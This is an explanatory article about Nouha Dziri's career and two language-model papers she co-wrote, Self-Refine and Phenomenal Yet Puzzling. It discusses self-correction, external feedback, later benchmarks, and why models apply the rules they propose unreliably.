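# Nouha Dziri's work on self-refinement and inductive reasoning in language models

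## Nouha Dziri, the two papers and the ideas they rest on

Nouha Dziri is a computer scientist who studies the reasoning and safety of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use these models to answer questions, write code, and criticise and correct the models' own output. Dziri co-wrote two papers on this last use. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, criticise the draft and rewrite it. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed a model a few examples, had it guess the rule behind them, and sent the guess back for correction where it failed. Both methods work only if wrong answers are detected, and the two papers' results differ considerably on whether the model can detect them alone.

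### Career

Dziri studied at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, where Osmar Zaiane supervised both her master's degree, which she finished in 2018, and her doctorate. Her curriculum vitae lists the doctorate as ending in December 2022, and the university's record lists her graduation in spring 2023. During her studies she interned at Google Research and Microsoft Research and spent a year as a visiting researcher at McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

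Her subject then was dialogue systems that write fluent replies but get the facts wrong, a fault that researchers call hallucination. Her thesis, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models* (Dziri, 2023), described several remedies, including Neural Path Hunter, which she and three co-authors published in 2021. It let a dialogue model write a reply, then corrected likely errors by looking them up in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. Dziri (2022) presented it in a Stanford seminar, *Towards Building Faithful Conversational Models*, as a way to reduce hallucinations about entities, such as people and places. Neural Path Hunter anticipated the later papers by drafting a reply and then refining it, but the knowledge that exposed the errors came from a database.

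Dziri joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, as a postdoctoral researcher in November 2022 and became a research scientist there in August 2023. On her home page, she describes co-leading the safety and post-training work for OLMo, Ai2's openly released language model. Post-training is further training that turns a program that only continues text into a usable assistant. In April 2025, the Singapore Conference on AI's *Nouha Dziri* (2025) page still listed her as safety lead at the institute.

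She has since moved to Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) lists her affiliation as Cohere Labs and gives a Cohere contact address for her. Cohere (2026) announced an online session on the paper for 30 October, with Dziri among the speakers. Mila's *Nouha Dziri* page lists her as an independent visiting researcher, which is compatible with a post at a company. Her home page does not yet reflect the move.

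### The two papers

*Self-Refine* appeared as a preprint in March 2023, while Dziri was a postdoctoral researcher, and at the NeurIPS conference that December. Madaan and colleagues tested whether a model could improve its own first attempt without further training or outside help. They used seven kinds of task, including dialogue, school mathematics and making computer programs faster. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* followed in October 2023 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Qiu and colleagues asked how models compare with people at inferring rules, and tested models on four sets of puzzles with known answers. They also ran Self-Refine on the same puzzles for comparison.

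Dziri led neither project. She is eighth of sixteen authors on *Self-Refine* and tenth of eleven on *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*. The first-named author in this field has usually done the largest share of the work. That was Aman Madaan of Carnegie Mellon University for *Self-Refine* and Linlu Qiu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, which Qiu worked on as an intern at Ai2. Dziri's page on dblp, the standard computer science bibliography, lists fifteen authors for the *Self-Refine* preprint. Katherine Hermann of Google joined for the conference version, and Dziri's place is the same in both. Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, and it doesn't show which experiments or ideas came from Dziri.

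Dziri was most closely involved with the same questions in *Faith and Fate*, a May 2023 study of the limits of models in multi-step problems, on which she is first author. She lists it alongside both papers in *Publications*.

All the models in the two papers date from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4, the strongest of them, is several generations behind current models.

### Prompts and feedback

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model to continue. It may be just a question or instruction, or it may begin with a few solved examples, in which case researchers call it a few-shot prompt. A user who wants plurals might write "cat, cats; box, boxes; city," and the model would continue the pattern with "cities". The examples don't change the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training, so they affect its output only while they are in the prompt.

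Few-shot prompts play different roles in the two papers. Madaan and colleagues used them to show a model what good criticism looks like, with each example containing a task, a draft and a comment on the draft. This let them avoid training the model, though the examples still gave it a little human guidance. Qiu and colleagues sought to improve on few-shot prompting. A model that writes "cities" may have worked out a rule for English plurals or may simply have seen the word often, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

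Feedback is information about what is wrong with an answer. Self-feedback comes from the model that wrote the answer, and external feedback comes from any other source. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 398. If it then rereads its working and comments on it, the comment is self-feedback, which may catch the mistake or wrongly call the answer correct. If a calculator returns 408, that is external feedback, and it shows the error whatever the model concludes about its own working. Other examples of external feedback are a teacher's remark, an error message from a programming tool, and a score from a second model.

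Unlike a calculator, which supplies a missing fact, self-feedback adds no outside information, so it can help only where a model recognises a fault more readily than it avoids one. That is quite plausible for prose. Madaan and colleagues give the example of a person who writes "Send me the data ASAP" to a colleague, sees on rereading that it sounds rude, and softens it. The writer already knew how to be polite but didn't use that knowledge the first time. The case is weaker for a wrong multiplication, because whatever caused the mistake may well lead the model to approve it.

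### From examples to a rule

Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from a few examples. Rule application means using a given rule to work out the output for a new input. A person or program can reach the one right answer by following the rule exactly, but induction has no such guarantee because many rules can fit the same few examples.

Qiu and colleagues open with a small puzzle about lists of numbers. The rule "select the smallest item" fits two of the examples but not the last, and "select the first item" is the better rule. The lists below are invented but follow the same pattern.

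| List | Correct output | "Select the smallest item" | "Select the first item" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 9, 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 8, 4, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 8, 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Solving the puzzle takes four steps. The solver first *proposes* a candidate rule, or hypothesis, such as "select the smallest item", which is reasonable after seeing the first two lists. The solver then *applies* the rule to each list, getting 2, 1 and 3, and *checks* these results against the correct outputs. The last result should be 6, not 3, so the solver *revises* the hypothesis by writing a new rule that takes the mismatch into account. The new rule, "select the first item", goes through the same steps and matches all three outputs.

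Qiu and colleagues themselves count three steps: proposing, selecting and refining rules. Selecting a rule involves both applying it and checking the outputs. These are worth separating because checking is easy once the outputs are there, but it is only as reliable as the application before it. Someone who misapplied "select the smallest item" to the last list and got 6 would keep a false rule, while someone who made a mistake applying "select the first item" would reject the right one. A solver may therefore propose good rules and still fail because it judges them by incorrect outputs.

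A revised rule can match every example in the table and still be worthless. "Select the smallest item, except that 6, 8, 3 gives 6" does this, because its exception only records the case that the original rule got wrong.

A rule can match every example and still be wrong. "Select the item just before the largest" also yields 2, 1 and 6. A fourth list, 5, 3, 9, would distinguish the two rules, since the first item is 5 and the item before the largest is 3. Qiu and colleagues therefore split each puzzle's examples into seen ones, from which the model had to find the rule, and unseen ones, on which they graded it.

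Their method, iterative hypothesis refinement, uses a language model to propose several rules and later revise the best one. A symbolic interpreter, an ordinary program that follows a rule exactly as written, applies each rule to the seen examples, and the rule's score is the number of outputs it gets right. In the table, "select the smallest item" scores two out of three and "select the first item" scores three out of three. The model then receives external feedback in the form of the examples its best rule got wrong, each with the right output beside the rule's output, which leaves very little room to dispute any single error.

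Self-Refine uses one model to write, criticise and rewrite the draft, without such a division. The four steps fit this method only loosely. Drafting corresponds to proposing and rewriting to revising, but there is often no rule to apply, because a polite email or a readable program does not usually follow from one. The model checks the draft using its own judgement and does any calculation this requires itself.

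Qiu and colleagues had another reason to separate the steps. They point out that most earlier studies of induction in language models gave a model some examples and a new input, then graded only its answer. That grade doesn't show whether a wrong answer came from a bad rule or from a good rule badly applied, or whether a right answer came from a rule at all. If the model has to write its rule down, a researcher can have both an interpreter and the model apply it, then compare the results. This comparison revealed the gap between proposing and applying rules that the word "puzzling" in the paper's title refers to.

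### Where the ideas came from

Systems for revising machine-written text existed before 2023, but Madaan and colleagues wanted to avoid the data collection and training that these systems required. According to their survey of earlier work, many systems relied on a refiner, a separate model trained on large numbers of paired examples to turn poor drafts into better ones. Those pairs were expensive to collect. Some researchers trained the refiner on a model's own output instead, but they had to retrain it for each new kind of task.

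The feedback also cost money. People give good feedback, and several members of the team, including Madaan and Niket Tandon, had earlier built systems that learned from human corrections. To save human effort, other groups trained a reward function to score each answer in place of a human judge. The score is a single number, which can show that an answer is poor but not where the fault lies. Researchers often use these scores in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model then improves during training without seeing comments on a particular draft. Other systems took corrections from compilers or Wikipedia's edit history, each of which serves a single field.

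The loop in Self-Refine resembles the process described in research on human writing and problem-solving. Madaan and colleagues cite Herbert Simon's 1962 work and Linda Flower and John Hayes's 1981 theory of writing, and they treat drafting and self-revision as basic to how people solve problems. The parallel suggests why the method might work, but it isn't evidence that it does, because people who revise a text can also look things up, test what they have made, or come back to it the next day.

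Qiu and colleagues drew on an account from the psychology of induction, which they attribute to Heit (2000) and to Fränken and colleagues (2022). It holds that people propose a hypothesis, test it against what they have observed and refine it. Qiu and colleagues call this a compelling hypothesis but add that the precise mechanisms remain unknown, so the similarity between their method and human thought is a conjecture.

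An older mathematical tradition lies behind the method too. Bayesian models of concept learning start from a fixed set of possible rules and give each a prior probability, P(h), before any examples arrive. After seeing the data D, they update by Bayes' rule:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) × P(h)

For rules that allow no exceptions, P(D | h) is 1 if the rule reproduces every example and 0 if it misses one. In the list puzzle, the third list therefore reduces the probability of "select the smallest item" to zero. The probabilities of the two remaining rules stay in the same ratio as before. If "select the first item" started out four times as probable as "select the item just before the largest", and no other rule is under consideration, their final probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. A preference for simple rules is expressed by giving them a higher prior probability.

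The problem with this approach is that someone has to specify the possible rules in advance. A large set requires a great deal of computation, and a small one may leave out the correct rule. Many researchers settled for small programs in a restricted language designed for the purpose. Qiu and colleagues avoided the problem by having a language model write the candidate rules, in plain English for two of their four sets of puzzles. But their method carries only the best rule from one round to the next, whereas a Bayesian model would keep a probability for every candidate. If the first round's best rule is far from correct, the model has to revise that rule until it reaches the correct one.

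## How Self-Refine works and how much it improves answers

Self-Refine needs one language model and three prompts, one each for the draft, the criticism and the rewrite. If M stands for the model and the plus sign for joining pieces of text, the loop looks like this:

y₀ = M(draft prompt + task)

fₜ = M(feedback prompt + task + yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(rewrite prompt + task + y₀ + f₀ + … + yₜ + fₜ)

The draft is y₀, and fₜ is the model's criticism of version yₜ. The rewrite prompt contains every earlier version and criticism. Madaan and colleagues kept this history so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or when the criticism contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. In their experiments, the loop ran for at most four rounds.

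Self-Refine normally returns the last version as the answer. Writing acronyms is an exception, because a new acronym can be harder to pronounce or spell than the one before. The model scores each acronym, and Self-Refine returns the best one. In one example, four successive acronyms for the same title scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25.

Madaan and colleagues wanted criticism that identifies the faulty part and proposes a concrete change. They illustrate this with a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The model's draft adds the numbers one by one, which is correct but slow. The model then criticises the draft as brute force, recommends the formula n(n+1)/2, and rewrites the program to use it. For n = 100, this replaces about a hundred additions with one addition, one multiplication and one division.

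### Results on seven tasks

The team ran the loop on GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and compared each model's final answers with those it produced without the loop. The table gives GPT-4's results in per cent. They come from the conference version, because the May 2023 preprint has different figures for constrained generation.

| Task | What the figures count | Without the loop | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
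| Constrained generation: use 20 to 30 given words | Comparisons won | 4.4 | 61.3 |
| Dialogue: reply in a conversation | Comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal: turn a review into its opposite | Comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Code readability: make a program easier to read | Variables with meaningful names | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Acronyms: invent one for a title | Comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |
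| Code optimisation: make a program faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics: school word problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 percentage points, but that average mixes different quantities. The two dialogue figures add up to 100 because they are shares of head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4. The 49.2-point gap between them measures how much more often the refined reply won, not how much better it was. In sentiment reversal the two shares add up to only 40 because the other comparisons were ties. Code optimisation and mathematics are scored without a judge, and gains on those two tasks average 3.5 points across the three models, compared with 21 for all seven tasks.

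GPT-4 might favour refined text for reasons that people don't share, so the team tried other judges. Claude 2, a model from another company, preferred the refined dialogue replies by 64.7% to 30.6%. Human judges preferred them by 47.6% to 19.7% and had no preference in the remaining third of cases. The human judges were the paper's own authors, but they didn't know which replies had been refined. The preference for refined replies looks real, but it is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

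### Was it the criticism that helped?

Madaan and colleagues tested whether specific criticism matters by replacing it with generic advice, such as a request to make the code more efficient, and then removing it altogether. In sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. The differences were smaller in code optimisation, where the score fell from 27.5 to 26.0 and then 24.8, and in acronym generation, where it fell from 56.4 to 54.0 and then 48.0.

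The zero is less dramatic than it looks because, without criticism, the model had no clear instruction about what to change, so it repeated its text or made unrelated changes. In that task, the criticism supplied the goal as well as identifying what was wrong.

To check whether Self-Refine does better simply because the model gets several attempts, the team had ChatGPT write four independent answers. Human judges still preferred the refined answer to all four. This test covered only sentiment reversal and acronyms, and it didn't equalise the number of model calls. A draft followed by three rounds of criticism and rewriting takes seven calls, compared with four for four independent answers.

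The method also depends on a capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, could write first drafts but often failed to write criticism in the required format. Even when the team supplied the criticism, the model often repeated its draft or invented a conversation. When ChatGPT criticised and rewrote Vicuna's drafts, the score in mathematics rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, but ChatGPT alone solves about 75% of the problems.

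Small models still have this weakness. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic questions. After a wrong answer, the model was given the correct answer and wrote itself a hint that didn't reveal it. The hints raised accuracy by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only the questions they had got wrong and so couldn't replace a right answer with a wrong one.

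### Why mathematics barely improved

In mathematics, ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of cases was that everything looked good, although it had solved only 74.8% of the problems. Even if all the remaining feedback criticized wrong answers, ChatGPT must have approved at least three quarters of its mistakes. Madaan and colleagues explain that an error may be in a single line of a solution that otherwise looks consistent.

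They then used the known correct answers to decide which solutions the model should rewrite. The paper's main text gives the resulting gain as more than 5 points, but the appendix lists gains of 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and less than 1 for GPT-4. Even with this help, the models repaired at most about one in seven of their wrong answers. A model that learns its answer is wrong still has to find the mistake and correct it.

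The team also read 35 cases from mathematics and code optimisation in which the loop had failed. In 33% of them the criticism mislocated the error, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6% involved good criticism followed by a faulty rewrite. The sample is small and pools two quite different tasks, but it suggests that the criticism is the weak step. In a third of 35 successful cases, the rewrite still fixed the problem although the criticism was partly wrong.

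In one mathematics test, where ChatGPT received plain instructions instead of solved examples, Self-Refine raised its score from 22.1% to 59.0%, but much of the gain came from adding a missing line of code. 71% of ChatGPT's first programs lacked the line that returns the result. Self-Refine brought no improvement when the first program was valid.

### The case against self-correction

The best-known criticism is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Huang, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, using prompts taken mostly from other studies of self-correction. On 200 problems from the set that Madaan and colleagues had used, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers to decide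 when to stop.

GPT-3.5 kept its answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The size of the loss depended on the wording of the review prompt. GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, dropped from 91.5% to 88.0% when told to report serious problems, but by only half a point, or one problem in 200, when told to verify the answer and explain. None of the prompts produced a gain, so the evidence that self-review doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

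The two teams hardly disagree about mathematics, since Madaan and colleagues found a gain of at most 0.2 points. Huang and colleagues add that the extra computation has better uses. When they had ChatGPT answer each problem nine times and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose from 76.7% to 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues had a separate objection to Self-Refine's results on other tasks. If the draft prompt leaves out part of the task and the feedback prompt supplies it, the second answer will be better even if the model's self-criticism is worthless. They tested this on constrained generation, where the original draft prompt didn't make clear that the text had to contain all the given words. They added a sentence that said so and measured the percentage of the words that ChatGPT used.

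| Draft prompt | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Original, results from the preprint | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| With the added sentence | 81.8 | 75.1 |

One extra sentence did more than the whole loop, and running the loop afterwards made the text worse.

Other prompts that Madaan and colleagues published have a similar flaw. In the instruction-only version of sentiment reversal, they first asked the model for a positive review, then asked it why the review was not *very* positive. For acronyms, they first asked only for an acronym. Their feedback prompt then listed five qualities, including easy pronunciation and spelling. GPT-4 used four of the five to pick the winner, so the first draft was judged on criteria the model had not seen when writing it.

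In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also classed Self-Refine as a study that used weak prompts to generate its first drafts. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompts alone, except in tasks unusually well suited to the method. They found better evidence for reliable external feedback and for large-scale training in self-correction.

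The refined texts also may not have been better than the originals. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) reports that refined sentences in constrained generation often just grew longer, and refined reviews became more and more positive. Models choosing between their own versions preferred the refined one only about 54% of the time.

The dialogue results are the best evidence against the objection that Self-Refine's gains come from vague draft prompts. In the instruction-only version, the draft prompt already lists ten qualities of a good reply, such as being relevant, specific and engaging, yet Self-Refine still raised ChatGPT's share of wins from 23.0% to 48.8%. Huang and colleagues tested their improved prompt on only one of the seven tasks, and they accept that self-correction may help with style and safety, which models judge better than they judge reasoning. Some of the results on reasoning are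 also positive. Madaan and colleagues report gains of 2.0 to 4.8 points on five other reasoning tasks, including working out dates, though these were selected from a larger collection. Neither team measured how much of the gain on sentiment and acronyms would remain if the draft prompts stated every requirement.

### Newer models

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested self-refinement again, with 34 models and 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models could revise their answers over five turns, either unaided or with a list of the criteria they had missed.

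The models improved very little when they revised unaided. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the test, went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 2.1 points on its own, but when given a list of the criteria it had missed, it went from 18.7% to 98.4%. To separate finding faults from fixing them, Lee and colleagues also gave Gemini the full checklist without telling it which criteria it had missed, and it reached 75.8%. Gemini could evidently fix many of its faults once it knew what the answer had to contain.

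This comparison probably overstates the value of pointing out faults. Lee and colleagues had models write most of the checklists from reference answers, so a criterion may reveal part of the solution. The pass mark is also so strict that it hides partial progress. An answer that goes from meeting six of ten criteria to meeting nine fails both times. And the unaided models received no examples of good criticism, while those in Self-Refine's main experiments did.

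Some results were more encouraging. Claude Opus 4.1's score in law rose by 7.8 points when it revised its answers without help, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did slightly better than comparable ordinary models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

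*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tested 19 newer models on writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as an exact word count or a ban on certain words. The feedback was reliable because the program listed every remaining violation after each attempt. The model had up to eight revisions to remove them all. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

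Each model revised its own draft in the main test, so a model that revised well might have started from a better text. Jiang and colleagues checked this with four small open models and 240 tasks that required an exact length. In each comparison, Llama 3.1 8B and one of the other three models revised the same drafts with the same kind of feedback, and Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher. On drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama succeeded in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%. Small models therefore differ greatly in how well they act on correct feedback. The strongest models have almost no trouble with it, at least when the feedback is as precise as "remove twelve words".

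The study also found that models can repeat past mistakes even when, as in Self-Refine, the prompt includes their earlier drafts and feedback. Among failed attempts at an exact length, 84.8% included a draft that repeated an earlier one character for character. When Jiang and colleagues deleted this history for Llama 3.1 8B after such a repeat, the model was 42.2 percentage points more likely to produce something new, but its final success rate rose by only 10.8 points. For some other combinations of model and task, deleting the history made repetition worse.

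### What a before-and-after score leaves out

All these studies grade whole answers before and after revision. That is enough to decide whether a loop is worth using on a given task, provided that the draft prompt is complete and the comparison accounts for the extra calls to the model. But the change in score is a net figure, the number of answers that revision corrected minus the number it made wrong. On RefineBench, the pass rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 barely moved between its second and third versions, from 8.5% to 8.6%. Lee and colleagues found that, over the same step, 19.1% of results went from correct to incorrect and 8.1% from incorrect to correct.

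When a model fails a math problem, the score for its whole answer can't show whether it chose the wrong method or made a mistake carrying out the right one. Researchers can make that kind of distinction with the puzzles of Qiu and colleagues.

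## Testing whether models can apply the rules they propose

Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 write down a rule for each puzzle, then measured separately how good the rule was and how well GPT-4 could use it. To choose among GPT-4's rules, a program scores each rule h by the share of the k seen examples it gets right:

s(h) = (1/k) × Σ 1[I(h)(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where I(h)(xᵢ) is the output the program gets by applying h to the input xᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct output. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so a rule that gets six of eight examples right scores 0.75. The search ends when a rule scores 1 or the rounds run out. The fullest version of the method allowed five rules per round and three rounds, or fifteen guesses in all.

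### Four sets of puzzles

| Dataset | Example | Rule | Tasks | Seen and unseen examples per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE: find which objects switch on a light | Blue rubber sphere → on | The blue sphere triggers the light, the red cube doesn't | 100 | 6 and 4 |
| MiniSCAN: translate commands in made-up words | siun mcneilt → BLUE BLUE BLUE | "siun" means BLUE, "mcneilt" repeats what precedes it three times | 100 | 14 and 10 |
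| List Functions: transform a list of numbers | 9, 7, 1, 8, 2, 3 → 7, 1, 8 | Remove the first number and the last two | 250 | 8 and 8 |
| MiniARC: transform a 5 × 5 grid of colours, written as numbers | A frame of 1s around a block of 0s → a frame of 0s around a block of 7s | Clear the frame and fill the inside with 7s | 130 | 3 and 3 |

For ACRE, the program only looks up each object in GPT-4's list. For MiniSCAN, GPT-4 writes grammar rules, and a parser applies them. For the other two datasets, GPT-4 writes its rules in English, then translates them into Python code for the computer to run.

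### Rules compared with direct answers

Qiu and colleagues report two measures of accuracy. Raw accuracy is the share of unseen examples answered correctly, averaged over tasks. Task accuracy is the share of tasks in which every unseen example is answered correctly. The table gives both for GPT-4 as percentages, with raw accuracy first. In the last two columns, GPT-4's rules come from the full version of the method.

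| Dataset | Direct answers | Self-Refine | Rules applied by a program | Same rules applied by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 / 28.0 | 70.0 / 32.0 | 82.5 / 59.0 | 77.8 / 47.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 / 0 | 46.3 / 0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 67.6 / 0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 / 39.6 | 67.4 / 52.0 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 65.8 / 50.0 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 / 13.8 | 15.1 / 9.2 | 18.7 / 14.6 | 10.8 / 5.4 |

GPT-4 did clearly better on three datasets when a program applied its rules than when it answered directly. On MiniARC, direct answering had much higher raw accuracy, and the two methods' task accuracy differed by only one task out of 130. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some MiniARC puzzles depend on matching visual patterns, which are hard to put into a rule.

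The gains come largely from allowing several attempts. On List Functions, GPT-4 reached a raw accuracy of 51.6% when it proposed a single rule, well below its accuracy when answering directly. Proposing five candidates raised this to 62.4%, and two more rounds of refinement raised it to 71.2%. GPT-4 is therefore good at proposing candidate rules, provided that something reliable selects the best one.

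In the Self-Refine baseline, GPT-4 had to apply each rule itself and give itself feedback on the result. On MiniSCAN, it did worse this way than when it answered directly. Qiu and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, since their own method has the help of a program.

They also tested longer lists and larger grids than those in the seen examples. Performance generally fell more for direct answers than for rules, as one would expect if many of the rules captured the real operation.

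### The same rules in GPT-4's hands

The paper's central comparison is in the last two columns of the table. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a rule it had proposed earlier and a new input, without the original examples, and asked for the output. Accuracy fell on all four datasets, most sharply on MiniSCAN, where raw accuracy went from 93.3% to 67.6% and task accuracy from 85% to 0%.

The zero looks like total failure, but task accuracy magnifies the gap. Each MiniSCAN task has ten unseen examples. If GPT-4 gets each one right with a probability of 0.676, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is

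0.676¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

or two tasks in a hundred. A result of zero is not far from that.

The same calculation for the program gives an expected completion rate of about 50% (0.933¹⁰), but it completed 85% of the tasks. The program applies a bad rule consistently, so its 67 errors in 1,000 outputs all fell in 15 tasks. GPT-4 got 324 outputs wrong and made at least one mistake in every task, including the 85 in which its rule was good enough for a perfect score. Those 85 tasks are the clearest evidence that GPT-4 has trouble applying its own rules.

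But the MiniSCAN tasks are less varied than their number suggests, because Qiu and colleagues built them from the examples of one earlier study and changed the made-up words. If GPT-4 regularly failed on one type of command in that set, that alone could bring task accuracy close to zero. List Functions has 250 different operations, so it is a better guide to the size of the problem. Task accuracy there fell from 61.2% to 50.0%.

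Asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not close the gap. Raw accuracy fell to 65.5% on MiniSCAN, and task accuracy fell from 47% to 25% on ACRE. Taking the most common of five answers made almost no difference.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 also had trouble applying the rules they proposed. On MiniSCAN, Claude 2's rules gave a raw accuracy of 41.2% when a program applied them and 4.0% when Claude 2 did. These models were weaker at proposing rules too, and on List Functions their direct answers had higher raw accuracy than their rules did.

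### Do models understand their own rules?

Qiu and colleagues' own method gives a reason to doubt their conclusion that models "fail to understand their proposed rules". For List Functions, GPT-4 translated its English rules into Python, and the researchers found on inspection that the programs often represented the rules faithfully. A model that can turn "remove the first element and the last two" into working code understands the rule in at least one useful sense, although it is less reliable at applying the rule to a particular list.

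Carrying out a long procedure without mistakes is a separate skill, and people find it hard too. The researchers did not expect a model to match a program, and they note that their human studies left out many of the tests they ran on models. In particular, they did not ask people to apply their own rules to new inputs. In the earlier study behind MiniSCAN, people got about 80% of the commands right on average. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get all ten commands right about 11% of the time.

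GPT-4 lost 12 points of task accuracy on ACRE, which is harder to explain because applying the rule there requires no long calculation. The rule is a short list of objects, each marked "on", "off" or "undetermined". GPT-4 still did better with its own rule than when it answered directly from the examples, so it was making some use of the rule.

The evidence fits the narrower claim that GPT-4 could often state a rule correctly and still apply it unreliably. Whether that counts as a failure of understanding depends on whether understanding a rule includes being able to follow it every time.

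### Later tests of applying rules

A simpler test gives the model a correct rule, which removes any doubt about the rule's quality. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes such a test with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. The model had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. It was instructed to assume that they were, scan from left to right, and switch its answer if it found a counterexample. The instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew longer. Since the rule was the same at every length, the difficulty was in continuing to follow it.

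Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, used a text-based adventure game. The player reads accounts of earlier quests, works out a hidden rule (such as which weapon defeats which kind of guardian), and then has to act on it over several moves. The researchers compared each model's accuracy at naming the right item or sequence of steps with its score when playing the game. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.10 lower when playing if the rule concerned items and 0.27 lower if it concerned the order of steps. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.20 lower on items when playing, but 0.11 higher on steps.

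Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Winning the game on the second try earns less than half the credit of winning on the first, whereas the direct answers have no penalty for extra attempts. Zheng and colleagues also tested seven people, who outscored every model on average. Even people who could state the rule well did not always play efficiently, so the gap between knowing a rule and acting on it is not unique to language models.

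*Think Through a Bottleneck* (Zhu, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable models in these later tests, on 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the model must translate more. The models could not run code. In two of the three conditions, a model first wrote a rule in words, and a separate call to a model then applied it. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved on the first run.

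| Method | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.3 | 64.6 |
| Written rule, revised with Self-Refine | 25.0 | 32.6 |
| Written rule, revised with Zhu's method | 46.5 | 63.1 |

Zhu's method, Hourglass, splits the work into separate conversations and passes on the rule but not the reasoning that led to it. Gemini scored 79.9% with up to five runs of Hourglass, compared with 68.1% when answering directly. GPT-5.5 still scored slightly higher when answering directly.

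The low scores don't measure how well these models apply rules, because the model applying the rule also saw some of the original examples and could partly work from those. A run also counted only if it reproduced four held-back translations exactly, a requirement that direct answers didn't face. Since both written-rule methods used the same procedure for applying rules, Zhu attributes the difference between them to the quality of the rules. The results show that putting a rule into words could still lower a strong 2026 model's accuracy when it had no program to run the rule.

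### How good are the rules?

Qiu and colleagues found several weaknesses in the rules that models proposed. They first corrupted some of the List Functions examples by changing one or two numbers in the output. With the full method, one corrupted example out of eight substantially reduced GPT-4's performance. Warning the model that some examples might be wrong helped only partly.

The method may be part of the reason bad examples lower GPT-4's accuracy. When GPT-4 had one guess and no feedback, a single bad example lowered task accuracy only from 42.4% to 38.8%, though two lowered it to 23.6% and four to 12.4%. In the full method, the correct rule scores seven out of eight on a puzzle with one bad example, and GPT-4 is then told to revise a rule that is already correct.

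People also wrote worse rules from corrupted examples. Without a warning, the share of rules that raters judged to fit the examples at least as well as the competing rule fell by 57.6% for GPT-4 and 38.9% for people. With a warning, it fell by about the same amount for both, 31.3% for GPT-4 and 33.6% for people.

Unfamiliar words caused a smaller problem. In MiniSCAN, the made-up commands normally translate into English colour names. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the colour names with more made-up words, so that "dax" might translate to "zup" instead of "RED", GPT-4's single-guess task accuracy fell from 46% to 38%. The grammar was the same, so the change should not have affected a solver relying only on structure. More rounds of revision did not make up the loss.

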